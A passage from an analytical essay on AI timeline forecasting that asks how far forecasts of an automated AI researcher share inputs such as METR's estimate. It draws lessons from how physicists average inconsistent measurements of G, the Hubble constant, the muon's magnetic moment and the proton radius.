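| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | METR's estimate |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 | METR's estimate |
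| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 | METR's estimate and Anthropic staff's self-reports |
| Davidson's simple model of AI speeding up its own research | some time in 2027 | METR's estimate |
| Extending the share of research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 | a chart from Anthropic |
| Extending the growth in labour uplift | mid-2028 | Anthropic staff's self-reports |

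The dates span about sixteen months, which is close agreement for this field. But four of the six methods start from METR's estimate, and the other two start from figures that Anthropic collected about itself. METR's evidence also came from inside Anthropic. According to Lorica, METR's team spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The main measurement was an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If that index overstates recent progress, the four dates based on METR's estimate are all too early.

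The two methods that don't use METR's estimate give dates at the later end of the range, perhaps only because both ignore the extra speed that automation would add. The filtered model includes it, which is one reason its date is the earliest. Self-reports could also be too optimistic, which would make the date from labour uplift too early.

Estimates from outside Anthropic can also rely on its data. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation starts from Anthropic's figure that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24, and assumes the code is as good as before. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The company had also found Claude's code somewhat worse than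 its employees' code in late 2025.

Cotra found a rough match between METR's estimate and the self-reports of Anthropic staff. This is better evidence of agreement because a benchmark index and employees' impressions can be wrong for different reasons, though both measurements are of the same company.

The same caution applies to counting forecasters. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people revising their timelines in response to METR's report, including the AI researcher Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Because these revisions respond to the same report, they mostly repeat one piece of evidence.

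### Are surveys, crowds and compute models independent?

Expert surveys, crowd forecasts and compute models have all moved towards earlier dates, and Sarma and colleagues think that this consistency "across independent methods strengthens the signal". They add that all the methods have significant limitations.

The methods are less independent than their agreement suggests. AI researchers who answer surveys, many Metaculus users and the people who build timeline models have seen the same charts of compute and benchmark scores. ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so researchers and the Metaculus crowd were reacting to the same product. Sarma and colleagues write that compute models increasingly shape expectations and investment in AI.

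Investment connects the methods too. AI companies forecast very capable systems, and investors who believe them pay for data centres. The data centres make compute grow faster, so compute models give earlier dates. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a similar loop in which higher revenue pays for more compute. The forecasts may still be right, because the extra compute is real and could bring TAI sooner. But if investors lost confidence, compute models would give later dates, and surveys and crowds probably would too.

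Agreement about direction is also weaker evidence than agreement about a date. Three independent methods that each had an even chance of moving earlier or later would all move earlier one time in eight. The three that moved still give different dates, with the researchers' median at 2047 and the crowd's at 2030.

Bond yields and the semi-informative priors model share the fewest inputs with these three methods, and they offer little support for earlier dates. Neither is strong evidence against those dates, but only the methods most exposed to the same information agree on them.

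### Shared evidence can still be good evidence

A defender of the early dates can reply that if AI improves faster than anyone expected, every method that accounts for AI progress should give an earlier date. Measured growth in effective compute was far above Cotra's forecast, which was a good reason for the compute models' dates to move.

One strong piece of evidence can also justify a large change by itself. Suppose someone gives SAR a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, or odds of 1 to 4. They think METR would certainly produce an estimate this high if SAR were on the way, and would have a 20% chance of producing one if it weren't. The estimate then favours SAR by 5 to 1, and the odds become 5 to 4, or 56%. Treating three methods that use the estimate as three separate pieces of evidence would wrongly multiply the odds by 125 and give 97%. However many methods use the estimate, their agreement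 can't favour SAR by more than 5 to 1, because a misleading estimate would affect them all.

Running several methods on the same evidence is still useful, because it tests how much the answer depends on the method. The November results suggest that someone who accepts METR's estimate should expect SAR in 2027 or 2028 under a fairly wide range of models, but agreement among those models can't make METR's estimate more reliable.

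Mowshowitz thinks the estimate needed little support, because it matched what OpenAI and Anthropic had been reporting about their own progress. OpenAI's data would be especially valuable, since they come from a different company. But the survey of OpenAI's researchers that Tadepalli relied on points to a much smaller effect. Mowshowitz puts the probability of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting.

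### Drawing a map of shared inputs

A forecaster can estimate the correlation by tracing each method's inputs back to whoever first measured or guessed them, then estimating how far each date would move if an input were wrong by a typical amount. Inputs used by several methods produce the shared error. The map below shows this for the three August anchors, using invented numbers of months.

| If this input is wrong | Time horizon | Coding uplift | Revenue |
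|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| The author's judgement about parameters | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| The anchor's own data | 10 | 7 | 12 |
| Total error | 14 | 12 | 16 |

The total is the square root of the sum of the squares. To get the correlation between two anchors, the forecaster multiplies their entries for each shared input, adds the products, and divides by the product of the two totals. For time horizons and uplift this is (8 × 8 + 6 × 6) ÷ (14.1 × 12.2) = 0.58. The three pairs average 0.52, which makes the anchors worth about 1.5 methods. If the author's judgement could shift the dates by 12 months instead of six, the average rises to 0.69 and the anchors are worth only about 1.26. (The formula assumes errors of equal size, so this is approximate.)

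The map's entries are guesses, because nobody can know the methods' errors until transformative AI arrives, but they still help show which new evidence would be most useful. Adding a fourth method whose errors also correlate at 0.7 with those of the first three raises their effective number from 1.25 to 1.29. A fourth method that is equally accurate but shares none of their errors raises it to 2.25, if the forecaster gives it enough weight. An assessment like METR's at OpenAI or Google would therefore be more useful than another extrapolation from Anthropic's figures, though it could still share any flaw in METR's approach.

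Statisticians have found similar gains from modelling overlap directly. In *Partial Information Framework* (2015), adding forecasters beyond about thirty made no difference to methods that treat each forecast as a noisy measurement of the same quantity, but a method that estimated how much the forecasters' information overlapped kept improving. It beat a method using log odds by 17–21% on questions where some of the uncertainty had already been resolved, but by only about 2% on questions that were still very uncertain. TAI forecasts resemble the very uncertain questions, so mapping the overlap between methods is more useful for avoiding false confidence than for producing a more precise date.

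## How do physicists average measurements that disagree by more than their errors allow?

Physicists often have to combine measurements that differ by more than their stated errors can explain. The best-studied example is Newton's gravitational constant, G, which sets the strength of gravity between two masses. Laboratories have been measuring it for more than 225 years, and modern results still differ in the fourth digit. G is a simpler case than TAI in one respect, because the laboratories are all trying to measure the same thing.

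Merkatas, Toman and colleagues (2019), in *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value*, combined 16 measurements of the gravitational constant, G, in several ways. In units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², the values run from 6.67191 to 6.67559. Each has a stated error of one standard deviation, so the true value should lie within that distance of the measured value about 68% of the time. The median stated error is 0.00026, but the standard deviation of the 16 values is 0.00109, about four times as large.

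### The weighted mean and the test of consistency

Physicists normally combine measurements x_i with errors u_i by giving more weight to the precise ones:

w_i = 1 ÷ u_i²

mean = Σ w_i x_i ÷ Σ w_i

error of the mean = 1 ÷ √(Σ w_i)

Halving a measurement's error therefore quadruples its weight. For G, the weighted mean is 6.67429, with an error of 0.00004. That error is calculated only from the stated errors, so it would still be 0.00004 if the 16 values were ten times further apart.

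Chi-squared measures whether the values are too far apart:

χ² = Σ (x_i − mean)² ÷ u_i²

If the stated errors are right, χ² should be about n − 1 for n measurements. For 16 measurements, it should be about 15 and exceed 25 only 5% of the time. For the 16 measurements of G, χ² is 198. Two experiments account for more than half of that. The 2014 result from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) in France is 7.8 stated errors above the mean, and a 2010 result from the JILA laboratory in Colorado is 6.8 below it. Without these two, χ² would still be about 90, where 13 is expected.

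Physicists call a gap like this a tension, and count it in standard deviations:

tension = |x_1 − x_2| ÷ √(u_1² + u_2²)

If the errors are independent and normally distributed, chance produces a tension of two or more about 5% of the time, three or more about 0.3% of the time, and five or more less than once in a million. JILA's 6.67260 ± 0.00025 and BIPM's 6.67554 ± 0.00016 are 9.9 standard deviations apart. Even the two most precise measurements, which one Chinese team made by different methods and published together in 2018, are 2.7 standard deviations apart. Physicists also use this scale for the disputes over the Hubble constant and the muon. Because the stated errors are in the denominator, a large tension may only mean that someone underestimated their error.

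### Stretching every error by the same factor

In 1932 the physicist Raymond Birge proposed multiplying every stated error by a common factor, which is now called the Birge ratio:

R = √(χ² ÷ (n − 1))

For G, R = √(198 ÷ 15) = 3.6. Multiplying every error by R makes χ² equal n − 1, the value expected for consistent data. It also shrinks every weight by the same proportion, so the mean stays the same while its error grows from 0.00004 to 0.00014.

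With two equally precise measurements, the stretched error is always half the distance between them. For example, 10 ± 1 and 20 ± 1 average to 15 ± 5. The wider error rightly shows that the average is uncertain, but 15 may be a poor estimate if one of the two experiments was right.

*Model selection in the average of inconsistent data* (Mana, Massa and Predescu, 2012) gives a Bayesian justification for the ratio. If every error is too small by the same unknown factor, and all values of that factor were equally plausible beforehand, then R is its most probable value. However, the data may not determine the factor precisely. For G, Merkatas and colleagues give it a 95% interval of 2.2 to 4.6.

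The Particle Data Group's *Review of Particle Physics*, the standard reference for the properties of particles, uses the same ratio under the name "scale factor", or S. The group's rule depends on the size of χ² ÷ (n − 1):

| χ² ÷ (n − 1) | What the group does |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | Accepts the average and its error, if it knows of no problems with the data |
| Above 1, "but not greatly so" | Keeps the average and multiplies its error by S |
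| Very large | May give no average, or gives one with a cautious guess at the error |

The rule doesn't define "very large". For G the value is 13, so a physicist who followed the rule might well not use S. The Particle Data Group says its data are usually less troublesome than measurements of fundamental constants, because random error makes up more of the total error and is easier to estimate.

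When errors vary widely, the group calculates S from only the more precise experiments, leaving out any whose error is more than 3√n times the unstretched error of the mean. Imprecise experiments hardly affect the mean, but they can hide a disagreement among the precise ones. For G, the limit would be 0.00045, which excludes five of the 16 measurements and raises S from 3.6 to about 4.2.

Some physicists prefer not to enlarge the errors when measurements disagree. The Heavy Flavor Averaging Group, which averages measurements of particles containing heavy quarks, reports how probable the disagreement is and usually leaves the error unchanged, according to the Particle Data Group's *Heavy Flavor Averaging Group* (2026).

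The official value of G comes from CODATA, an international committee that recommends values for the constants of physics. It stretches the errors by the smallest factor that brings every measurement within two stretched errors of the mean. That factor is 3.9 for G, 1.7 for the frequencies of simple atoms and 2.5 for the fine-structure constant, according to *Space-Based Lock-In Determination of Newton's Gravitational Constant* (2026). Merkatas and colleagues think the criterion is too strict, because even if the errors on all 16 measurements were right, there would be a 53% chance that at least one measurement was more than two errors from the mean.

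### Dark uncertainty

Medical researchers who pool clinical trials usually add to the errors instead of multiplying them. In their random-effects model, each measurement has two sources of error:

x_i = G + λ_i + ε_i

Here ε_i is the error the laboratory knows about, with standard deviation u_i, and λ_i is an offset specific to that experiment. The offsets have mean zero and a standard deviation τ that is the same for all experiments. Metrologists call τ dark uncertainty because it becomes visible only when someone compares independent results.

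The most common estimate of τ comes from the amount by which χ² exceeds its expected value:

τ² = (χ² − (n − 1)) ÷ (Σ w_i − Σ w_i² ÷ Σ w_i)

For G this gives τ = 0.00056, about twice the median stated error. Each measurement's weight then becomes 1 ÷ (u_i² + τ²).

Adding τ² makes the weights more equal. The most precise measurements of G had 161 times the weight of the least precise one before the change, and have four times its weight after. The two Chinese measurements from 2018 fall from 47% of the total weight to 17%. Unlike Birge's method, this moves the mean. The five lowest values have fairly large stated errors, so they had little influence before. With more weight, they lower the consensus to 6.67399, with an error of 0.00025.

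Merkatas and colleagues object that both approaches penalize a result close to the consensus as much as one far from it. They propose a model with two levels of dark uncertainty, 0.0004 and 0.0011, in which each measurement has a probability of belonging to each level. The BIPM result probably belongs to the higher one. Their evidence for two levels over one is slight, since using two improved predictions of held-back measurements by less than half the uncertainty in that improvement.

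| Approach | Consensus value of G | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean with the stated errors | 6.67429 | 0.00004 |
| Birge ratio, 3.6 | 6.67429 | 0.00014 |
| CODATA's criterion, 3.9 | 6.67429 | 0.00015 |
| Random effects, τ = 0.00056 | 6.67399 | 0.00025 |
| Two levels of dark uncertainty | 6.67408 | 0.00024 |
| Linear pool | 6.67377 | 0.00117 |

The linear pool has by far the largest error because it treats each result as a possible answer, so its width reflects how far apart the results are, however many there are. The other approaches estimate the uncertainty in the average of the 16 results, which usually shrinks as measurements are added.

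Even experts' results depend on which method they choose. Merkatas and colleagues applied 14 variants to the same data and found that the consensus values differed by about 78% of their typical error. Other values of τ reached 0.00235, four times the estimate above.

### What happens if the model is wrong?

A physicist can't usually tell whether the real errors are multiples of the stated ones, as Birge's method assumes, or whether each experiment has its own offset. Bodnar and Eriksson (2021), in *Bayesian model selection*, describe a 2016 study in which researchers fitted each model to data simulated from the other and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true value.

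When the true errors were multiples of the stated ones, the random-effects intervals still contained the true value about 95% of the time. When the random-effects model was correct instead, Birge's method did much worse. Bodnar and Eriksson give its success rate as "roughly 0.45%", probably a misprint for 45%, since the method widens the interval to match the scatter. Even 45% would be far below the intended 95%.

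Birge's method fails in this case because it relies too heavily on the stated errors. Suppose one laboratory states an error a tenth the size of everyone else's but has an offset as large as theirs. Its result is no better than the others, yet Birge's method gives it a hundred times the weight. The random-effects model gives it about the same weight as the rest. Making the weights too equal wastes some information but still gives intervals that reflect the actual uncertainty.

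For G, the evidence slightly favours Birge's model over random effects. Bodnar and Eriksson compared the two models 120 times, using a different pair of measurements each time to set the starting assumptions. Birge's model did better in 107 of the comparisons, though typically by only about 2 to 1. Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, used a different criterion and found odds of about 6 to 1 in favour of multiplying the errors, as Birge's model does. Someone who accepts those odds might still choose random effects, because wrongly choosing random effects does much less harm than wrongly choosing Birge's model.

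### A new measurement

CODATA's most recent adjustment, *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024), used the same 16 measurements of G as the previous one, because the only new experiment it mentions had an error of 1.7%. In April 2026, NIST, the American standards agency, published a new measurement precise enough to compete with those 16. Stephan Schlamminger's team had spent ten years repeating the BIPM experiment with the same torsion balance, a device that measures gravity by how far it twists a thin metal strip. NIST describes the work as the first replication of a high-precision measurement of G.

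Schlamminger worried about unconsciously steering the result towards the French one, so he asked a colleague to subtract a secret number from some of the masses. He learned the number only in July 2024, while presenting the work at a conference. The final value was 6.67387, which is 0.0235% below the French result, a gap about ten times the French team's stated error.

The new value is 0.00012 below the random-effects consensus and 0.00042 below the Birge consensus. This is mild evidence for the random-effects model, but it comes from only one measurement, which has its own error.

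Kumar tested whether the NIST result fits the older data. He left out the 2014 BIPM result because the two experiments are closely related, and found that the errors on the other 15 results had to be multiplied by about 3.0. With the stated errors, the NIST result disagrees sharply with the older ones. If all the errors, including NIST's, are tripled, a disagreement of this size would occur 38% of the time. If only the older errors are tripled, the probability falls to about 2 in 10 million.

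The new experiment therefore fits the old ones only if its stated errors are also too small. The team measured G four ways, using copper or sapphire masses and a balance that either twisted freely or was held still by an electric force. The four results disagree by nearly three times as much as their errors allow, which is some evidence that those errors are too small.

### Is an unknown mistake like random scatter?

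The main objection to both approaches is that they treat mistakes as random. When a laboratory overlooks something, its result shifts by a definite amount in a definite direction, while the other laboratories' results are unaffected. One Chinese measurement, published in 1999, gave 6.6699 ± 0.0007. The team had not corrected for the air displaced by the masses or for their uneven density. The corrections raised the value to 6.6723, an increase of more than three times the original error. Stretching the error would have allowed for the mistake without helping anyone find it.

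Trassinelli and Maxton (2024), in *A minimalistic and general weighted averaging method for inconsistent data*, show how far one such mistake can shift an average. They simulated measurements of a quantity whose true value was 1, each with an error of 0.1, and added a false result of 1.5 with a stated error of 0.033. The weighted mean rose to 1.166. Applying the Birge ratio widened the mean's error from 0.019 to 0.054, but the true value was still about three of these wider errors below the mean.

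One recommended method treats each stated error as the smallest the real error could be. Because the real error might be much larger, a result far from the rest loses most of its influence on the average. In the simulation, this method gave 1.018 ± 0.047, close to the true value.

They also tried their method on the data CODATA had in 1998, when one precise measurement of G was far above the others. The weighted mean was 6.6827, and scaling by the Birge ratio of 23.6 increased its error to 0.0063. Their method gave 6.6736 ± 0.0008, which is within its error of today's value of 6.6743. CODATA excluded the high result from its average but published a large error of 0.010 to reflect the disagreement. In 2004, two of the physicists who had made the high measurement reported that it contained a large systematic error.

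Physicists usually can't tell which errors are too small, so the Particle Data Group writes, "we assume they are all underestimated by the same factor". It cites Barry Taylor, who compared several ways of averaging inconsistent measurements and found that quite often the main body of results was wrong and the outlier was right. In those cases, discounting outliers would make the average worse. Taylor concluded that choosing which data to include matters more than choosing the formula, and the group spends much of its effort on that choice. It treats a large scale factor as a warning to readers, who can look up the original measurements and average them differently.

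The random-effects model describes the results fairly well when different laboratories make different mistakes. Each mistake has a specific cause, but some results will be too high and others too low, which looks much like random scatter to someone who doesn't know the causes.

But stretching the errors should not replace looking for the cause of the disagreement. Kumar found a pattern in the NIST data that a larger error would have hidden. The measured torque was always higher when the balance could twist freely, and by about the same amount, 1.9 piconewton-metres, for copper and sapphire. A calibration error proportional to the torque should have made the difference for sapphire less than half that for copper, and it fitted the data much worse. The team can check its apparatus for something that would cause a fixed offset, such as a small stray force.

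Neither approach can detect a mistake common to all 16 measurements, because such a mistake would leave χ² and τ unchanged. Forecasts that share an input have the same problem. Merkatas and colleagues therefore put the most hope in the variety of methods now used to measure G, some of which rely on different physical laws and are unlikely to share a mistake.

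## When do physicists decline to average?

Physicists average the 16 measurements of the gravitational constant, G, because all of them measure the same quantity and nobody can say which are wrong. They are more reluctant to average when the results fall into two groups that depend on different methods or assumptions, because the average may be a value that no evidence supports. Such splits have appeared in measurements of the universe's expansion rate, the muon's magnetism and the proton's size.

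### The Hubble constant

The Hubble constant is the rate at which the universe is expanding today. A value of 70 means that galaxies recede 70 kilometres per second faster for every extra megaparsec (about 3.3 million light years) of distance.

Astronomers can measure the Hubble constant by comparing the speeds of galaxies with their distances, but the distances are difficult to measure. Geometry gives distances to only a few objects, called anchors. Astronomers use the anchors to calibrate stars of predictable brightness, such as red giants at their brightest, or Cepheids, whose brightness can be calculated from their pulsation rate. They then use those stars to calibrate type Ia supernovae, which telescopes can see much farther away. Several groups had published values using different versions of these steps, but their results were not independent because they shared anchors and data.

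In March 2025 about 40 specialists met in Bern to produce a single local value of the Hubble constant. *The Local Distance Network* (Casertano, Anand and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers invited competing groups and used the published data of any group that declined to take part. Participants discussed each method, then voted anonymously on whether to put it in the main analysis (the baseline), use it only in variants, or exclude it. A method needed more than half of all votes, including abstentions, to enter the baseline. The votes were binding, and nobody calculated a combined value until voting had ended.

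Type Ia supernovae got all 32 votes and Cepheids got 28 of 29. One way of using type II supernovae got 15 of 32 and missed the baseline by two votes. Adding it later changed the result by only 0.02.

#### Combining the parts

Casertano and colleagues combined the measurements underlying the published values of the Hubble constant instead of averaging the values themselves. This let them account for errors that several measurements share. For example, the distance to the anchor galaxy NGC 4258 is uncertain by about 1.5%. If astronomers calibrated fifty supernovae from that galaxy alone, all fifty distances could be 1.5% too large, and averaging them would not remove the error. The group recorded each shared error once and gave less weight to measurements that mostly repeated one another.

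The result was 73.50 ± 0.81. Chi-squared was 118, close to the expected value of about 119, so the local measurements differed from one another by about as much as their stated errors implied. The Birge ratio would be almost exactly 1, and there was no sign of dark uncertainty.

Casertano and colleagues then repeated the calculation with one ingredient missing each time, to see whether the result depended on a single flawed method:

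| Left out | Hubble constant | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 73.50 | 0.81 |
| Cepheids | 72.51 | 1.30 |
| Red giants, and a method calibrated from them | 73.53 | 0.88 |
| Type Ia supernovae | 73.43 | 1.80 |
| The anchor NGC 4258 | 73.08 | 0.92 |
| All Hubble Space Telescope data | 73.75 | 1.33 |
| All James Webb Space Telescope data | 73.00 | 0.86 |

The largest change, a drop of about 1 when Cepheids were removed, overstates the effect of the Cepheid measurements. Cepheids provided the only distance for 20 of the 55 nearby supernovae, so removing Cepheids removed those supernovae too. When the group removed the same 20 supernovae but kept the other Cepheids, the value was 72.87, so only about a third of the drop came from losing the Cepheid measurements.

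Small changes are also less reassuring because the variants share most of their data and should agree closely even if the shared part is wrong. The group therefore divided the data into two routes with nothing in common, which gave 73.11 ± 0.92 and 73.45 ± 1.78.

Voting in advance also stopped the group from choosing the most dramatic result. A variant using every available method gave 73.99 ± 0.70, even further from the early-universe value. Casertano and colleagues advise against using it, because measurements from one of the added methods scatter more than their stated errors can explain.

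#### A value that depends on a theory

The other value, 67.24 ± 0.35, comes mainly from the cosmic microwave background, light that has travelled since the universe was about 380,000 years old. Physicists fit the standard model of cosmology to patterns in this light and then calculate how fast the universe should be expanding now. *Cracks in the Standard Cosmological Model* (Di Valentino, 2026) describes this as extrapolating the universe's evolution forward with a particular theory. The local value depends very little on that theory.

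The two values are 7.1 standard deviations apart, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Casertano and colleagues did not average them. A weighted mean would be 68.2, with an error of 2.3 after scaling by the Birge ratio. But if the standard model is right, the true value should be close to 67.24, and the local measurements must contain a large error. If the local measurements are right, the true value is about 73.5, and either the model or the early-universe data must be wrong. Nobody has a theory that naturally gives 68.2. Averaging would also ignore the most interesting possibility, that the gap is evidence against the model.

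Physicists have not found a replacement model that closes the gap. Di Valentino explains that changing how dark energy behaves in the recent universe conflicts with measured distances to supernovae and galaxies. Adding energy to the early universe leaves a gap of more than three standard deviations, unless researchers include the local value as an input to the calculation.

Efstathiou (2026), in *Late Time Dynamical Dark Energy and the CMB-Distance Ladder Tension*, rules out uncertainty about the universe's recent expansion as the cause of the disagreement. Instead of comparing values of the Hubble constant, he goes back a step and compares two figures for the true brightness of type Ia supernovae, one from nearby stars and one from the standard model fitted to the microwave background. The figure from nearby stars doesn't depend on how the universe has expanded, and the gap is still about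 seven standard deviations.

Efstathiou is less sure about the local errors. The Chicago-Carnegie group, which also measures local distances, consistently finds a value near 70 with an error of about 2, only 1.4 standard deviations from the early-universe value of 67.24. Efstathiou's own calculation from 17 galaxies gave values as high as 75.2, which differs from the network's baseline by twice the network's stated error, so he questions whether that error is large enough. But it would have to be almost four times as large to bring the baseline within two standard deviations of the early-universe value, and his own values are even further away.

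The gap remains in newer data. Roy Choudhury (2026), in *Updated 1.1% Precision Values of the Hubble Constant*, corrected the supernova measurements and got 73.26 ± 0.81, still 6.85 standard deviations from the early-universe value.

#### A method that avoids the dispute

Another way to test the local value is to measure distances without anchors, Cepheids or supernovae. When a galaxy lies in front of a quasar, a very bright and distant object, the galaxy's gravity bends the quasar's light into several images. The light in each image takes a different route, so a flicker in the quasar appears in some images later than in others. The delay, combined with a model of the galaxy's mass, gives the distances.

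Birrer, Cappellari and colleagues (2026, *TDCOSMO 2026*) applied this to 11 quasars. They chose their main analysis while the Hubble constant it produced was hidden, revealed the value on 23 September 2026, and published it unchanged as 71.1 km/s/Mpc, with an error of about 2.4. In the companion paper, Wong (2026), also titled *TDCOSMO 2026*, the result holds under several other models of dark energy and the shape of space.

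This value is 1.7 standard deviations above the early-universe value and 0.9 below the local one, so it favours the local side only slightly. When Birrer and colleagues combined it with two other methods that do not use the usual chain of distances, the result was still 2.7 standard deviations from the prediction based on the Planck satellite's data. They expect observations already approved for the Webb telescope to cut the lensing error from 3% to 1.5%.

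### The muon's magnetic moment

The muon is a heavier relative of the electron and behaves like a tiny magnet. The Standard Model of particle physics predicts the magnet's strength very precisely, so a mismatch with experiment could reveal unknown particles.

The least certain part of the prediction is the effect of particles made of quarks, which briefly appear and disappear around the muon. Theorists can estimate this effect either from data on how often colliding electrons and positrons produce such particles or with a lattice calculation, which simulates the force between quarks on a grid of points in space and time.

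In 2020 the Muon g−2 Theory Initiative, which coordinates the prediction, used collider data because lattice calculations were not yet precise enough. The collider experiments already disagreed somewhat, so the group enlarged its error bars. Its estimate was (6,931 ± 40) × 10⁻¹¹. The full prediction was about four standard deviations below the muon's measured magnetism, which many physicists took as a possible sign of new physics.

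Two results then undermined the estimate. In 2021 a lattice calculation gave a higher value, which brought the prediction within about two standard deviations of experiment. Later, CMD-3, a collider experiment in Russia, reported a higher rate of two-pion production, the most important process, than earlier experiments had found. Experts chosen by the Theory Initiative's steering committee questioned the CMD-3 team about every part of its analysis and found no mistake.

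Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*, judged that the collider results were now too far apart to average meaningfully. They also found no scientific reason to drop any of the data sets. They used the average of the lattice calculations, 7,132 ± 61, and gave no collider estimate rather than stretching the errors again.

The new estimate was higher by 201, or five times the error stated in 2020. This raised the predicted magnetism, and the difference from experiment is now 38 ± 63, which is within the uncertainty. If Aliberti and colleagues had kept the 2020 collider estimate and updated everything else, the gap would have been about 239, or roughly 5.5 standard deviations. The evidence for new physics therefore depended almost entirely on which estimate they used.

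A group that abandons the data that disagree with experiment and adopts a method that agrees invites reasonable suspicion. Aliberti and colleagues had a good reason that did not depend on the muon measurement, because the collider experiments contradicted one another. They also set a deadline for accepting new papers and published their prediction six days before Fermilab, the American laboratory that measured the muon, announced its final result. These steps are weak protection against bias, though, because Fermilab's final result agreed with those it had published in 2021 and 2023.

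A later lattice calculation, *The hadronic-vacuum-polarization contribution to the muon anomalous magnetic moment* (Alexandrou, Bacchio and colleagues, 2026), was better protected against steering towards an expected answer, because the team disguised their most important data during the analysis. They got 7,149 ± 81, which agrees well with the 2025 average and is 2.4 standard deviations above the 2020 estimate.

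Nobody has explained why the collider experiments disagree. Fermilab's *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026) finds the measurement fully compatible with the 2025 prediction, but adds that physicists must resolve the conflict between collider data and lattice calculations before they can make a firm comparison. The prediction's uncertainty is also about four times the experiment's, so the comparison could miss a small effect of new physics.

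The collider estimate is still changing. *A New Precise Measurement of the e⁺e⁻ → π⁺π⁻(γ) Cross Section* (Lees, Poireau and colleagues, 2026) uses a new way of telling pions from muons in data from BaBar, a collider experiment in California. For the energies studied, the new analysis gives a contribution of 5,259 ± 52, and combining it with BaBar's 2009 result gives 5,178 ± 41. The new value is higher than the 2009 result, which moves the collider estimate towards the lattice one.

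### The size of the proton

Physicists can measure the proton's radius by firing electrons at protons or by studying the light that hydrogen atoms absorb. The proton's size slightly changes the energy levels of the electron around it. Replacing the electron with a muon makes this change much easier to measure, because a muon is about 207 times as heavy and orbits that much closer (Gorringe, 2026).

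In 2010 the first measurement of this kind gave a proton radius of about 0.84 femtometres (millionths of a billionth of a metre). The established value, based on ordinary hydrogen and electron scattering, was about 0.875, a gap of more than five standard deviations. According to *The Proton Radius Puzzle* (2026), physicists were excited because the gap might have meant that muons and electrons interact with protons differently, which the Standard Model forbids.

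CODATA, the committee that recommends the value of G, declined to average the two measurements of the proton's radius. Its 2014 adjustment kept the larger radius and left out the muon result, although the muon result was far more precise. This avoided a meaningless compromise, but the official value stayed wrong for several more years.

New measurements of ordinary hydrogen did not settle the question at first. *Precision spectroscopy of the 2S-nP transitions in atomic hydrogen* (2025) reports that two laboratories studied the same transition with different laser techniques, and one result favoured the small radius and the other the large one. The thesis describes a further experiment whose result was still hidden from the team at the time of writing.

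Maisenbacher, Wirthl and colleagues published that result in *Sub-part-per-trillion test of the Standard Model with atomic hydrogen* (February 2026). They found a proton radius of 0.8406 ± 0.0015 fm, at least 2.5 times as precise as any other measurement from ordinary hydrogen. It agrees with the muon value and is 5.5 standard deviations from CODATA's 2014 value. *The Proton Radius Puzzle* concludes that the puzzle "is no more", although different analyses of electron scattering still give different radii.

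The older and larger body of evidence was wrong, and the newer muon measurement was right. With a gap this large, the random-effects model would have weighted the two sides roughly equally. An equal average would have been 0.858, which differs from the new experiment's result by more than 11 times that experiment's error. The ordinary weighted mean would have done well because it would have given almost all the weight to the precise muon measurement. But the same formula would pull the Hubble constant towards the early-universe value, whose small error depends on a disputed theory. Precision was a good guide for the proton because the muon measurement's stated error turned out to be accurate, which nobody could be sure of in 2010.

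### What forecasters can borrow

The most useful habit for AI forecasters is to make their choices before seeing the answer. Someone combining timeline models could decide in advance which models to include, which target to forecast, when to stop accepting new evidence, and how to set the weights. This would have helped in November, when the AI Futures Project's date for SAR depended on which past speed-ups its simulations had to match. Choosing that requirement before seeing the dates would have removed any temptation to pick the one that gave a more welcome date.

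Choosing in advance how to combine methods gives only partial protection against bias. The vote in Bern stopped the astronomers from adjusting the combination after seeing its result, but they already knew what values the main methods had produced when they voted. AI forecasters are in the same position, since most of them know roughly what date each method gives.

Forecasters can also blind some of their analysis. A team fitting a trend to METR's time horizons could ask a colleague to remove the models' names and stretch the time axis by a secret factor. The team would learn the doubling time only after choosing which models to include and which curve to fit. Blinding works much less well for parameters that people set by judgement, because anyone who chooses a doubling time for coding uplift, as Kokotajlo did, can work out in seconds what date it implies.

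**Leaving out one ingredient at a time** is easy to copy, but forecasters should leave out sources of evidence as well as methods. If we use the midpoint of each range, the median of Lifland and colleagues' six dates for SAR is about September 2027, and dropping any one method moves it by less than a month. That stability looks even more reassuring than the table for the Hubble constant.

But leaving out METR's estimate removes four of the six dates and moves the median to early 2028, and leaving out all evidence from Anthropic removes all six. Casertano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing whole telescopes and anchor galaxies, along with everything that depended on them, and by having enough data to build two separate routes. AI forecasters don't yet have a second route to SAR that is nearly as well measured as the first.

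Finally, forecasters can **publish the gap between their methods' results and look for the step where it first appears**. Efstathiou learned more by comparing supernova brightness than by comparing Hubble constants, because the brightness comparison left out a disputed step. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about each stage separately and found that economists and AI experts disagree more about growth than about AI progress. A single average growth rate would have hidden this.

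### Where the comparison with physics fails

The biggest difference is that physicists can measure the same thing again. The proton puzzle ended because a team built a better experiment, 16 years after the first muon result. TAI will arrive at most once, and by then the forecast will no longer be needed. Forecasters can only remeasure inputs, such as the growth of effective compute or the speed-up from AI. This can reveal a wrong input, as it did for Cotra's growth rate, but it can't confirm the forecast date.

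The Hubble dispute is also different because one side has a fairly direct measurement, so the gap can test the theory behind the other. Every TAI forecast is like the early-universe value, because it uses a theory to extrapolate from present evidence. If a compute model gives 2030 and an economic model gives a date after 2100 for the same event, at least one set of assumptions is probably wrong, but the gap doesn't show which.

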